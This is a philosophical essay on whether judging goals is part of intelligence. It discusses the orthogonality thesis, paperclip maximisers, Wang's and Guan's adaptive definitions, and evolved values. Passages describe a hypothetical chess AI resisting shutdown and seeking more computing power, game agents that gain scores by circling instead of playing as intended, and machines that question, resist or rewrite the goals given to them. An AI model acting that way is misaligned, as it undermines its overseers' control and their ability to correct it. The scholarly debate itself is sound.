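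If it is easy to turn Scientist AI into an agent, that is also a reason to think Scientist AI would be intelligent without goals. A short program could ask it questions, act on the answers and report the results back. If the combination were very good at achieving goals, most of its intelligence would have to come from Scientist AI, since the short program does very little of the reasoning.

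## Is judging which goals to pursue part of intelligence?

Parfit imagines a man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. The man otherwise looks after himself sensibly, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no reason for his indifference, which Parfit calls "a bare fact" about him.

Bostrom says the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, but this follows mostly from his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He also argues that this definition is practical because instrumental skill matters most when we want to predict what a powerful system will do. That is a good reason to study instrumental skill, but it doesn't show that judging goals isn't part of intelligence.

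It is also doubtful that the man always chooses his means well. Suppose that on Monday he is due to have a slight ache on Wednesday, and he pays £10 to swap it for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays another £10 to swap back. He is now £20 poorer and still due to have the ache. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, by the philosopher Sharon Street, considers a version of the case in which his preferences change in this way at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that the man's earlier and later selves then work against each other, with the earlier ones scheming to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers.

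A clever planner could avoid losing the £20 by making the Monday booking impossible to cancel. But he would then achieve his Monday goal by thwarting his Tuesday one, and we can't say how well he has done until we decide which day's goals count.

Bostrom's verdict has some appeal even if we don't accept his definition, because the man might be a brilliant engineer whose colleagues never notice anything odd. But suppose a friend asks him why pain should matter less on a Tuesday, and he has never thought about it and sees no need to. If he were this incurious about engineering, we would consider him less intelligent.

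### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that writers on the dangers of AI have used "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. They reconstruct a common argument like this:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival.

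The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The argument depends on it because a machine that was certain to have good goals would be no threat, even if nobody could control it.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, and a superintelligent machine has much more of it in almost every area. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. Because the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow.

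Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the argument still fails. The orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the instrumental part of a superintelligent mind, and the rest of that mind might reject the goal.

Müller and Cannon next use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a mind that far surpassed ours should be able to do the same. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of time. The premise would be safe if no goal were better than any other, because there would then be nothing to discover by reflecting. But Müller and Cannon say that people who warn about AI have neither stated this assumption nor defended it.

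If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero play board games far better than any person, but they are not dangerous, because they evaluate only the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a more worrying chess computer, which infers that it would play better with more computing power and that it can't play at all if someone switches it off. To infer this, it has to work out what is relevant besides the chessboard.

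Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could widen its view like this would not also ask whether its own goal was worth pursuing. If it can work out that being switched off would stop it winning, it should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning.

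However, the general isn't a good example of judging goals. She gives up the battle to help win the war, and she may never ask whether the war is worth winning. Her thinking is much broader than the soldier's, but it could still be entirely about means.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that these are two kinds of intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He thinks it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

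He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, since people can. But he expects it to change that goal rarely, if ever, except in special circumstances. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would still compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping the old goal would nearly always produce more.

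The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worthier than paperclips by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

This answer has the same weakness as saying that the doctor who smokes must want to smoke more than she wants to stop. If we redescribe an agent's old goal every time it changes its mind, no change of mind can count against the theory. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

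His more general claim also proves less than it seems to, because an ability can help us achieve goals without being the ability to achieve them. Good eyesight, for example, helps with almost everything we do, but it isn't the ability to succeed at those things. Even if every part of intelligence is useful for some goal, judging goals could still be one of those parts.

### Does ethical reflection go beyond means?

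Müller and Cannon's main example of non-instrumental intelligence is ethical reflection. They imagine a superintelligent Go player that can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, yet can't see that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. The Go player can consider whether killing everyone is bad. But intelligence also helps us avoid false conclusions, which is why more intelligent people are less likely to decide that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a superintelligent player won't conclude that it is.

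But "bad" doesn't usually mean "bad for my own goals". A burglar can agree that burglary is wrong and still want to do it. Häggström accepts that "bad" might refer to objective moral truths. He says such truths would change the machine's goal only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and knowing them would make it act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out.

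In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung focuses on whether knowing what is right leads to doing it. A machine might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers, yet not care about doing what it ought to do. Some people, whom philosophers call amoralists, may be like this too, and Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real examples. Moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. But Dung points out that internalists can accept that people like this exist, and deny only that they sincerely make the moral judgements they express.

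Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, but his argument doesn't show that intelligence is purely instrumental. If he is right, a superintelligent machine could be better than any philosopher at judging goals and still make paperclips. Its skill at judging goals would be part of its intelligence even if it never used that skill to choose its own goals.

Skill in ethics is different from skill in predicting what people will approve of. The difference matters because someone who equates intelligence with achieving goals could say that the machine's skill in ethics is still instrumental, since it helps the machine predict approval. But in a society that accepted slavery, someone who could predict all her neighbours' moral opinions might have done very well, while someone who realised that slavery was wrong might have lost her friends. If there was a moral truth to realise, the second person understood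 something that the first did not.

This example is convincing only if people can be right or wrong about which goals are worth pursuing. Many philosophers think they can. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. Häggström adds that people can discuss ethics seriously without being realists, as he does himself. We can ask, for example, whether someone's moral views are consistent, although a person with consistent views could still have terrible goals.

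Moral learning may also be harder to separate from other learning than Dung's paperclip machine suggests. The philosopher Peter Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and suggests that we may develop a single capacity for noticing what matters, morally and otherwise. Dung thinks current AI systems give some reason to doubt this, because developers can train a system to maximise almost any score very well. Some programs, for example, have learned to get high scores in video games by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on an equally wide range of scores could produce a system that handles many complex real-world tasks.

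### Which kind of intelligence do we want?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that defining intelligence as purely instrumental is a choice about values. On such a definition, becoming more intelligent has nothing to do with getting better at working out what matters. We could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could question the goals people gave it, and perhaps resist them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that whether we want such machines should affect how we define intelligence.

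They compare intelligence to health and well-being, concepts we use both to describe and to evaluate. But the comparison doesn't show what we are evaluating when we call someone intelligent, which might be only their skill at finding ways to achieve their goals.

An agent can also object to a goal for instrumental reasons. An employee whose manager tells her to sell faulty heaters may refuse because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. She has judged her manager's goal by whether it conflicts with her own, without asking whether her own is worth pursuing.

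Groups provide a better example of what the instrumental definition leaves out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, or met at times when women had work to do at home. Excluding women made the groups less efficient, which is a failure to find good means. But it also made them less fair and kept women out of discussions about what the forest was for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, regard such discussions as a use of intelligence. A group that wants to serve "the common good" can't look for the best means until its members have some idea of what the common good includes.

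### What counts as a good career?

People have the same difficulty with their own goals. Leila is 18 and wants a good career. She can't work out the best way to get one until she decides what a good career would be, because that affects whether she should apply to medical school or learn to make furniture.

*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) describes a similar problem in engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which each passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel straight there. The idea sounds excellent, but nobody could ask suppliers to bid for the parts until someone had decided exactly what to build.

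*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that many philosophers reject the view that practical reasoning is always about means. Aurel Kolnai went further in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends" and held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. For example, once Leila knows she wants to be a surgeon in Leeds, finding the quickest way to become one is more like a technical problem, which a careers adviser could solve for her.

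David Wiggins, in his interpretation of Aristotle, distinguishes two ways something can contribute to an end. It can be a means to the end, as a cloak is to keeping warm, and we know what warmth is before we choose a cloak. It can also be part of the end, as helping patients might be part of a good career. On this reading, working out what the end consists of is an intellectual problem that requires practical wisdom.

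The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts parts of an end as means, and its example is playing one measure of a sonata. Leila's problem could be treated as one of choosing means in this sense, but a pianist can look at the score to see which measures belong to the piece, while Leila has nothing similar to show her what the parts of her end are.

In *Specifying ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) calls what Leila has to do specification, and distinguishes it from both applying a rule and finding means. Leila might replace "a good career" with "work that helps people and leaves my evenings free". She can't deduce the new goal from her original one, and the new goal isn't a means to something she had already defined.

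Leila could also specify her goal badly. If she defined a good career as whatever job she happened to get, she would be certain to succeed. People do something similar when they fail to win a Nobel Prize and then decide they never wanted one. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* asks how we can avoid specifying a goal arbitrarily, and points out that our other goals are relevant, although they may conflict. If Leila also wants to be useful and to see her friends, these goals give her reasons to reject some definitions of a good career and accept others.

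Specifying a goal causes a problem for any definition of intelligence as success. In Guan's formula, P measures how well an agent's actions served its goal. There is no definite P until Leila specifies her goal, so a high P can't be what makes her good at specifying it. We could use a broader measure, such as how satisfied she is with her life at 50, but she might be satisfied only because she chose something undemanding.

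### Did she want it all along?

Followers of Hume can answer that Leila is finding out what she already wants. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines instrumentalism as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot, except where one end affects how far we achieve others. His theory of desire makes the Humean answer plausible. Roughly, you desire something if fully and vividly imagining it would please you. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still wants his children to be happy, because imagining their happiness would please him.

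Fehige adds that we should ask how a person would feel when calm, sober and awake, and whether she would be happier imagining that something was true than that it was false. If Leila imagines the night shifts and difficult conversations of medicine as well as the grateful patients, and still likes the thought more than that of doing something else, then she already wanted to be a doctor, even if she had never considered it.

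On this view, Leila is using reason to discover a fact about herself, which Hume would allow. Her reasoning also fits the goal-achievement definition, because knowing what you want helps you get it. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's agents always seek reward but have to learn from experience what brings it.

This is probably a good description of many career decisions. Bostrom says we often let our goals drift because we don't know exactly what they are, and Häggström suggests that people try out different aims until they find one that suits them. Häggström thinks this flexibility may be a symptom of confusion rather than a sign of intelligence. His closest human example of the wholehearted dedication he expects from a paperclip machine is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin. This comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks such single-mindedness goes with intelligence.

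It is less clear that we always discover a desire that was already there. Suppose Leila dislikes the thought of medicine but spends a summer working in a hospital and grows to love it. Did she discover a desire or acquire one? If fully imagining the work means knowing everything the summer taught her, we can say the thought of medicine would have pleased her all along, had she fully imagined it. But if we can include any experience that changes someone's feelings, every new desire counts as a discovery, and the Humean answer can't be tested.

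*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* argues that finding out what we really want can also show that our desires are incompatible, so that reason requires us to revise them. Leila may want to be a surgeon and to be at home every evening, and then learn how often surgeons work at night. A Humean would tell her to follow the stronger desire. That works if one desire is clearly stronger, but if neither is, there may be no fact about which she wants more. She might still decide thoughtfully, by considering how each life would fit with everything else she cares about, or thoughtlessly, by tossing a coin.

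Neither side can easily prove the other wrong. In *Practical reasoning*, another part of the same book, Richardson admits that he and his opponents share no core concept of rationality. But even on the Humean view, Leila needs to be good at working out what her goal is, and she could lack this skill while being very good at finding means. An adequate definition of intelligence as success would have to count this skill, which it can't do if it starts with a goal that someone else has already specified.

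### Changing a goal for the sake of the old one

The fact that intelligent people change their final goals also doesn't by itself refute the instrumental view, because changing a goal can serve the goals someone has now. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to end up loving it for its own sake. She may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or want experiences that only a parent can have.

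A machine might change its goal to make a promise believable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example in which a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise. Suppose that her being nice is worth 10 paperclips to the machine and the reward uses up 3. With its original goal, the machine gets nothing, because Alice isn't nice. If it gives itself a new final goal of keeping its promises, and Alice can see that it has done so, it gets 10 − 3 = 7. The change is therefore worthwhile even for a machine that cares only about paperclips before making it.

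The machine would benefit only if other agents could see at least part of its goals and if their behaviour mattered to it. Miller and colleagues think that under fierce competition, machines that began with very different goals might end up with nearly the same ones. If so, some combinations of intelligence and goals would not last in that environment, although they might in others. Each machine would still have changed its goals for instrumental reasons.

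Häggström has a more extreme example, in which a paperclip-making machine gives up its original goal. A more powerful machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

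To refute the instrumental view, we need an intelligent change of goal that doesn't serve the agent's old goals and isn't a discovery of what it already wanted. Parfit's man could provide one. Suppose he thinks about his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, realises that pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday, and starts to care about all his future days equally. This change doesn't serve his old goals. On a Monday, he would expect it to bring him more pain on the days he cares about, because he would stop moving pain to Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he cares about his present pain, but the change would come too late to prevent it, and he is still indifferent to later Tuesdays.

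If Parfit's man, who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, starts to care about it, has he understood something? On Fehige's theory, he might have cared all along, if vividly imagining next Tuesday's agony would have upset him. But Parfit's description rules this out, because the man really doesn't care. If we think that he has understood something and not merely changed, then judging goals is part of intelligence. A Humean has to say that one preference has replaced another, and that the man has shown no more intelligence than someone who stops liking jazz.

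## What does it mean to define intelligence as the adaptation of motivations?

When Parfit's man starts to care about future Tuesdays, he changes what he wants. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, this change shows intelligence only if it helps him reach some goal. Definitions of intelligence as adaptation may count a change like his as intelligent in more cases, depending on whether they refer to the adaptation of behaviour, beliefs or motivations.

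### Adapting behaviour

Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. He thought the most important part of intelligence was judgement, which he equated with the ability to adapt to circumstances. Someone with good judgement could be very intelligent despite lacking other abilities, like Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. He also studied a girl whose memory was far better than his own but who had hardly any judgement, and he did not consider her intelligent.

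Here the person adapts by fitting what she does to her situation. In one of Binet's easiest tests, an examiner offers a child a piece of chocolate and a wooden block of about the same size, to see whether she puts only the chocolate in her mouth. The test presupposes that she wants chocolate. Binet told examiners to greet each child warmly, appeal to her curiosity and pride, and perhaps give her a sweet if she would not answer, because the examination depended on her good will. But he kept good will separate from what he was measuring. He also set aside children he called unstable, who were rebellious and probably inattentive, because they were not necessarily less intelligent than others.

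The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called intelligence "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation". The computer scientist Pei Wang quotes this phrase in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* to support his own definition. In Piaget's theory, schemes adapt. A scheme is an organised way of acting or thinking that someone can use again in new situations. A baby who can grasp a rattle will try to grasp a spoon in the same way. Piaget called this assimilation, because she fits the spoon into a scheme she already has. If a large ball slips out of her hand, she has to change the scheme, perhaps by using both hands, which Piaget called accommodation.

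Ernst von Glasersfeld, a philosopher who wrote about Piaget, divided a scheme into a situation the child recognises, an activity, and the result she expects from it. Guan divides a motivation in almost the same way. But Piaget was mainly explaining how children come to understand the world. Accommodation changes how the baby picks things up and what she expects to happen when she does, but she still wants the ball.

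### Adapting ends

The philosopher John Dewey thought that an intelligent person also revises her ends. He saw an end as a result that she foresees and uses to guide what she does now, so it should change as she learns what reaching it would involve. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he discussed Charles Lamb's comic story about the invention of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find that the meat is delicious, and soon people are burning down houses whenever they want pork. They treat pork as worth having without considering that they lose a house each time. Anyone who considered this would stop wanting pork, at least until somebody discovered that it can be roasted just as well over a small fire.

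This is an account of motivation, because the end itself changes. A follower of Hume could still accept much of it, since the people in the story also want somewhere to live, and giving up pork serves that existing goal. Dewey would reply that the wish for a house is no more fixed than the wish for pork. People could reconsider it too if houses turned out to cost too much. He denied that we ever get back to an end that nobody could have reason to revise.

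### Adapting without enough knowledge

Wang wanted a definition that AI researchers could use to decide what to build. An ordinary program solves a problem only if someone has already found a correct procedure and the computer has time to run it. People often manage without the procedure or the time. He therefore defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

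A nurse in a busy emergency department works under all the conditions he has in mind. She can do only so much at once. New patients arrive before she has finished with the others, and a correct decision may be worthless if she makes it too late. She also can't limit which problems patients come in with, so some will be new to her.

In Wang's theory, nearly the whole system adapts. In NARS, the reasoning program he designed on these principles, the rules of inference stay mostly the same, but experience can change the beliefs, skills and goals, and how the program divides its time among them. It may therefore handle the same question differently the second time. On this view, a fixed ability is the opposite of intelligence, however impressive it is. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) similarly takes it as an axiom that anything intelligent can learn. It observes that when a machine solves a problem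 without having acquired the relevant knowledge itself, people tend to conclude that its developers solved the problem.

In Wang's definition, adaptation doesn't have to succeed. A farmer who plants earlier after ten warm springs has adapted, even if a late frost kills the crop, because her past experience supported the change. Wang also accepts that intelligence isn't always an advantage. A fixed routine usually takes fewer resources in a world that hardly changes, and past experience doesn't help in a completely unpredictable one.

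This protects his definition from cases of bad luck, but it also seems to count someone as intelligent if she adapts sensibly all her life and never succeeds at anything. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which they think would bring the definition closer to how we use the word for animals and human experts. For example, we wouldn't call someone a chess expert just because she drew reasonable lessons from every defeat.

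Wang himself reintroduces success in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where he describes intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, and also as adaptation driven by experience. He compares degrees of intelligence only among similar systems, so a system more intelligent than seven out of ten comparable systems has a degree of 0.7. This version looks very similar to Russell's idea of doing as well as possible with limited computing power.

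Wang says bounded optimality selects one program from a given set, whereas NARS has to put together a new procedure each time, under unpredictable time pressure. This difference is smaller than it seems, because a computer that assembles new procedures is still running a program, as Wang acknowledges, so Russell could compare that program with all the others. Wang and Russell disagree more clearly about a program that never learns. If it got the best results its machine could achieve, it would be bounded-optimal, but Wang would call it an instinct.

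### Goals that outlive their purpose

The definition does not mention motivation, but Wang discusses it at length in the chapter on goals in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He divides goals into original ones, which the system starts with or receives from outside, and derived ones, which it works out for itself. In people, the original goals are innate drives such as hunger. Someone who wants to be healthy and believes that running is good for her will derive the goal of running.

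NARS doesn't immediately act on a derived goal, because doing so might ruin something more important. It first adjusts a number that measures how desirable the event is, given all the goals it has considered so far, and pursues the event only if the number is high enough. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) adds events that the system wants to avoid, and tests the idea on a few tiny problems in which the only action is to press. After 80 cycles of trying things at random, the system should press if that brings about something it wants or prevents something it doesn't want, and hold back if pressing would bring about something it doesn't want or prevent something it does. The system uses what it has learned about pressing to work out whether to want to press.

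A derived goal can also become independent of the goal it came from. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy in 1937. One of his examples was a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker with no need to sail. Wang extends the idea to every intelligent system and calls it goal alienation. A system with limited memory can't keep a record of why it adopted each goal. Even if it could, dropping a goal as soon as its original purpose disappears may be unwise, since other goals may depend on it or the purpose may return.

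A derived goal can even prevent the system from achieving the original one. Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) says that nobody can guarantee the two will stay consistent except in highly simplified situations. His book suggests that he thinks such inconsistency is both unavoidable and a good thing. He argues that a system could avoid it by adopting only goals it could prove were consistent with the original ones, but that the system would then be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. He also credits goal alienation with our love of music and games, and with the pleasure many high achievers take in the work itself.

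Wang therefore has an account of how motivations change, but the changes need not involve any judgement. The banker kept a desire after its purpose had gone, without ever working out that the sea was worth loving. If goals drift because memory is limited, drift may happen to intelligent systems without being part of what makes them intelligent. Wang also calls intelligence "value neutral", because the original goals can have any content. Bostrom could agree, although he might not expect a machine's goals to change so much.

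### What is a motivation?

Guan makes the change of motivations part of the definition of intelligence. He proposed this in the last part of his undergraduate thesis in mathematics and philosophy at Oxford. He starts by defining an agent as something that can initiate actions, and a motivation as whatever allows it to do so.

There are two ways to think about how motivations relate to actions. On one, which Guan calls the desire-based account, a motivation exists for the sake of the action it leads to, and the action is good if it gives the agent what the agent wants. This account treats desires as a fixed standard, so it is natural to ask only how well the agent satisfies them. Instrumental rationality follows from this account.

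On the value-based account, we judge an action by the motivation that produced it, and the motivation by the value it stands for. Suppose two students finish the same assignment, one out of fear of being told off and the other out of love for the subject. If all that matters is whether they finished, they did equally well. Guan says that on the value-based account the second student's action was better, because fear is a kind of pain and love of the subject is a kind of pleasure.

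Guan doesn't think we have to choose between these accounts, since motivations can both serve a purpose and produce actions. He builds his definition on the value-based one because he thinks asking whether someone acted intelligently means asking how the action came about, not what it was for. This is close to Block's reason for calling the lookup-table machine unintelligent. Guan also notes that "intelligence" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to understand", but a word's origin is weak evidence of what it means now, since "muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse".

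Guan defines a generative motivation as having three parts: a condition that triggers it, an expectation of what the agent will do, and a process that produces the action. For example, when a hungry person sees an apple, her hunger triggers the motivation, she expects to grab the apple, and the process moves her arm. The process can trigger smaller motivations, such as curving her hand, gripping and lifting, each with its own expectation. Motivations therefore form a network in which one can trigger or change another.

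The expectation is the part of a motivation that can turn out to be wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers of expert systems wrote rules such as "if the patient has a fever, order a blood test", which Guan regards as early attempts to model motivations. These rules have a condition and an action, but no expectation of what will happen next. He thinks a single unit in an artificial neural network, which takes in numbers and passes on another number, also lacks an expectation. He doubts that a single brain cell expects anything either, and suggests that a motivation might correspond to a group of cells.

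### Control

On the value-based account, a good motivation stands for something valuable, and Guan takes the value involved in intelligence to be control. If someone does what she expected to do, it is natural to say that she controls her action. Guan therefore calls a motivation controllable if, under its triggering conditions, it produces the action that the agent expects.

An agent can have only controllable motivations and still not be intelligent. Guan imagines an agent with a single motivation, which expects nothing and produces nothing. The agent is inert, but it has perfect control because its expectation always comes true.

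Intelligent people also have many motivations that they can't control. Some are hopeless because the expectation is impossible to meet. Guan's example is expecting to hit a wall without the wall pushing back. In others, the expectation is reasonable but the process is wrong, as when someone tries to sing a note and misses it.

Guan concludes that what matters is the ability to increase both the number and the proportion of controllable motivations. The two can move in opposite directions for a while. Suppose someone has ten motivations and can control eight of them. She takes up the violin and gains five more, none of which she can control yet, so the proportion falls from 80% to 53% (8 out of 15). After a year she can control four of the five. The proportion is back to 80%, but she now has twelve controllable motivations instead of eight. Someone who never tried anything new could have kept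 the proportion at 80% without learning anything.

Motivation adaptation is the mechanism that adds and adjusts motivations for the sake of control. It can change the agent's expectation to match what the agent does, change the process so that what the agent does matches the expectation, or create a new motivation, with a new expectation and process, through exploration. Guan defines an agent as intelligent if it can add and adjust motivations when its actions do not match its expectations. One agent is more intelligent than another if it is better at this.

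Guan defines an action as intelligent if the agent could adapt its motivations in case the action or its consequences turned out to be unexpected. Nothing unexpected has to happen. A driver who takes her usual route home acts intelligently if she would have found another way had the road been closed. Ryle's test for the marksman also depends on what the agent would have done if things had gone differently, but it tests whether the marksman would still hit the target rather than whether the agent would change its motivations.

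### The singer

Guan illustrates the whole process with a man who tries to sing a C and produces a B. If he aims for middle C, his vocal cords should vibrate about 262 times a second, but they vibrate only about 247, so he has a motivation that he can't control.

He first changes his expectation from a C to a B when he sings this way. He now knows how to sing a B, although he never set out to learn. He still can't sing a C, so he creates a second motivation, with C as the expectation and a faster vibration as the process. He adjusts the vibration until he hears the right note, then practises it. He may also sing the two notes one after the other to learn the difference.

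| Stage | Note he expects | Note he sings | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | C | B | No |
| He recognises the note | B | B | Yes |
| He tries a faster vibration and adjusts it | C | C | Yes |

He starts with one motivation he can't control and ends with two he can. What he already knows makes this easier. If he can sing a B and knows how to raise his pitch, he can look for C a little above B instead of trying notes at random.

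The singer wanted to sing a C throughout, so in the ordinary sense his motivation never changed. Guan uses "motivation" much more broadly, to include skills and habits, so learning to sing a note counts as gaining a motivation. Because his goal stayed the same, the singer is closer to Piaget's baby, who changes her grip but still wants the ball, than to Dewey's pork-eaters, who should stop wanting pork.

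But the definition also covers changes in what we care about, because a motivation can act on other motivations. Guan treats moral principles as motivations of this kind. Suppose a shopkeeper's new till overcharges customers, and she makes far more money than she expected. Her expectations and her actions no longer match. She could make them match by leaving the till alone and expecting the extra money. But if she is a utilitarian, who believes that she should produce as much happiness as possible for everyone, this higher-level motivation rules that out. She can adapt only by changing the process, which means fixing the till.

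The principle limits which expectations she can adopt, though it does not specify how to fix the till. Guan thinks that an agent could learn such principles the way it learns anything else, by adding motivations to the network, and that they would prevent it from adopting a harmful means to a good end. An agent asked to grant King Midas's wishes would never turn everything he touched into gold, because it would have no motivation that led to this action.

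Guan leaves open how the adaptation works. Each motivation might respond directly to a gap between what the agent expected and what it did. Alternatively, a small core of basic motivations, triggered by such gaps, might do the adapting. In that case, the wish to bring actions and expectations together would be a motivation like any other.

### Why evolution does not count

Species can also adapt without any individual learning. Over thousands of generations, for example, moths come to match the bark they rest on. If every kind of adaptation were intelligence, evolution would be intelligent, and perhaps anything that reproduced well enough would be too. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

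Guan excludes genetic evolution because genes are not generative motivations. They carry information about how to build a body, but they don't directly produce or expect any particular action. They also stay much the same throughout an animal's life, however often its actions have unexpected results. He therefore regards genes as part of the body. Evolution changes an agent's body, and he calls this instrumental adaptation to distinguish it from the adaptation of motivations.

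Wang also excludes evolution, but his reason is that intelligence requires changes that depend on the individual's past experience. The singer changes what he does because he heard himself sing a B. A mutation that protects a bacterium from an antibiotic normally occurs by chance, whether or not the bacterium has been exposed to the antibiotic, and then spreads because the bacteria that have it survive.

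The two reasons would lead to different conclusions about an imaginary animal that rewrote its own genes to suit its experience. Wang could count this as intelligent adaptation, but Guan could do so only if the genes also produced actions and came with expectations about them.

### Is evolved intelligence full of values?

Even if evolution isn't intelligent, it may explain where an agent's first motivations come from. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that evolution gave living things their values, and that their intelligence can't be separated from those values. He uses "value" to mean any systematic preference, such as a preference for sweet food.

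He starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die. Some things help it do this and others threaten it, so things can be good or bad for it in a way they can't be for a river. An animal can't learn which berries are poisonous by dying from them, so evolution has given animals what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before natural selection does. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit the berry out. Later selectors were more abstract. Pain makes you pull away from a thorn, but if you can see the bush and imagine the pain, you can walk round it.

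According to Heylighen, knowledge developed to serve these preferences. A bat's echolocation distinguishes insects, which it should approach, from obstacles, which it should avoid, and from empty space, which it can ignore. The bat doesn't build a neutral picture of the world and then decide what matters. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

That claim is about how animals became intelligent, and it doesn't show that anything intelligent must work the same way. Heylighen therefore adds an argument meant to apply to machines too. A chess game lasts about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. An agent has to ignore nearly everything from the start, and he thinks it can do this only if it has values that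 determine what is relevant.

Heylighen uses this argument against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He asks how a machine that cared only about paperclips could remove every obstacle to making them. It would have to consider termites, rust, floods, burrowing rodents and every living person. Replacing wood with metal would protect its factory from termites but increase the risk of rust, and replacing metal with concrete would bring other problems. He thinks a single overriding goal could never guide an agent through so many problems, whereas people manage because they have many partly conflicting values, each responding to a different kind of situation.

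Heylighen is right that no agent could work out the effect of every possible action on its final goal. But an agent with one final goal doesn't have to. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves in Go were worth considering, though it was rewarded only for winning. He could answer that Go has fixed rules and a small board, but people who devote their lives to a single cause don't list every possible obstacle either. They rely on rough rules that have worked before, and a paperclip maker could learn such rules too. It would then have many preferences about what to notice and what to try first, which could all help it make paperclips. Heylighen's argument shows that an intelligent agent needs many preferences, but not that any of them must be good or that they can't all depend on one goal.

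Heylighen's account of language models also weakens the link between intelligence and the struggle to survive. He calls their intelligence remarkable, but he thinks they have only "acquired preferences", which they pick up from human writing and from people's reactions to their answers. They don't have to keep themselves alive, and he thinks they can form their own goals only to serve the goals their users give them. If he is right about both their intelligence and their preferences, something can be very intelligent without the kind of values that evolution gave to animals.

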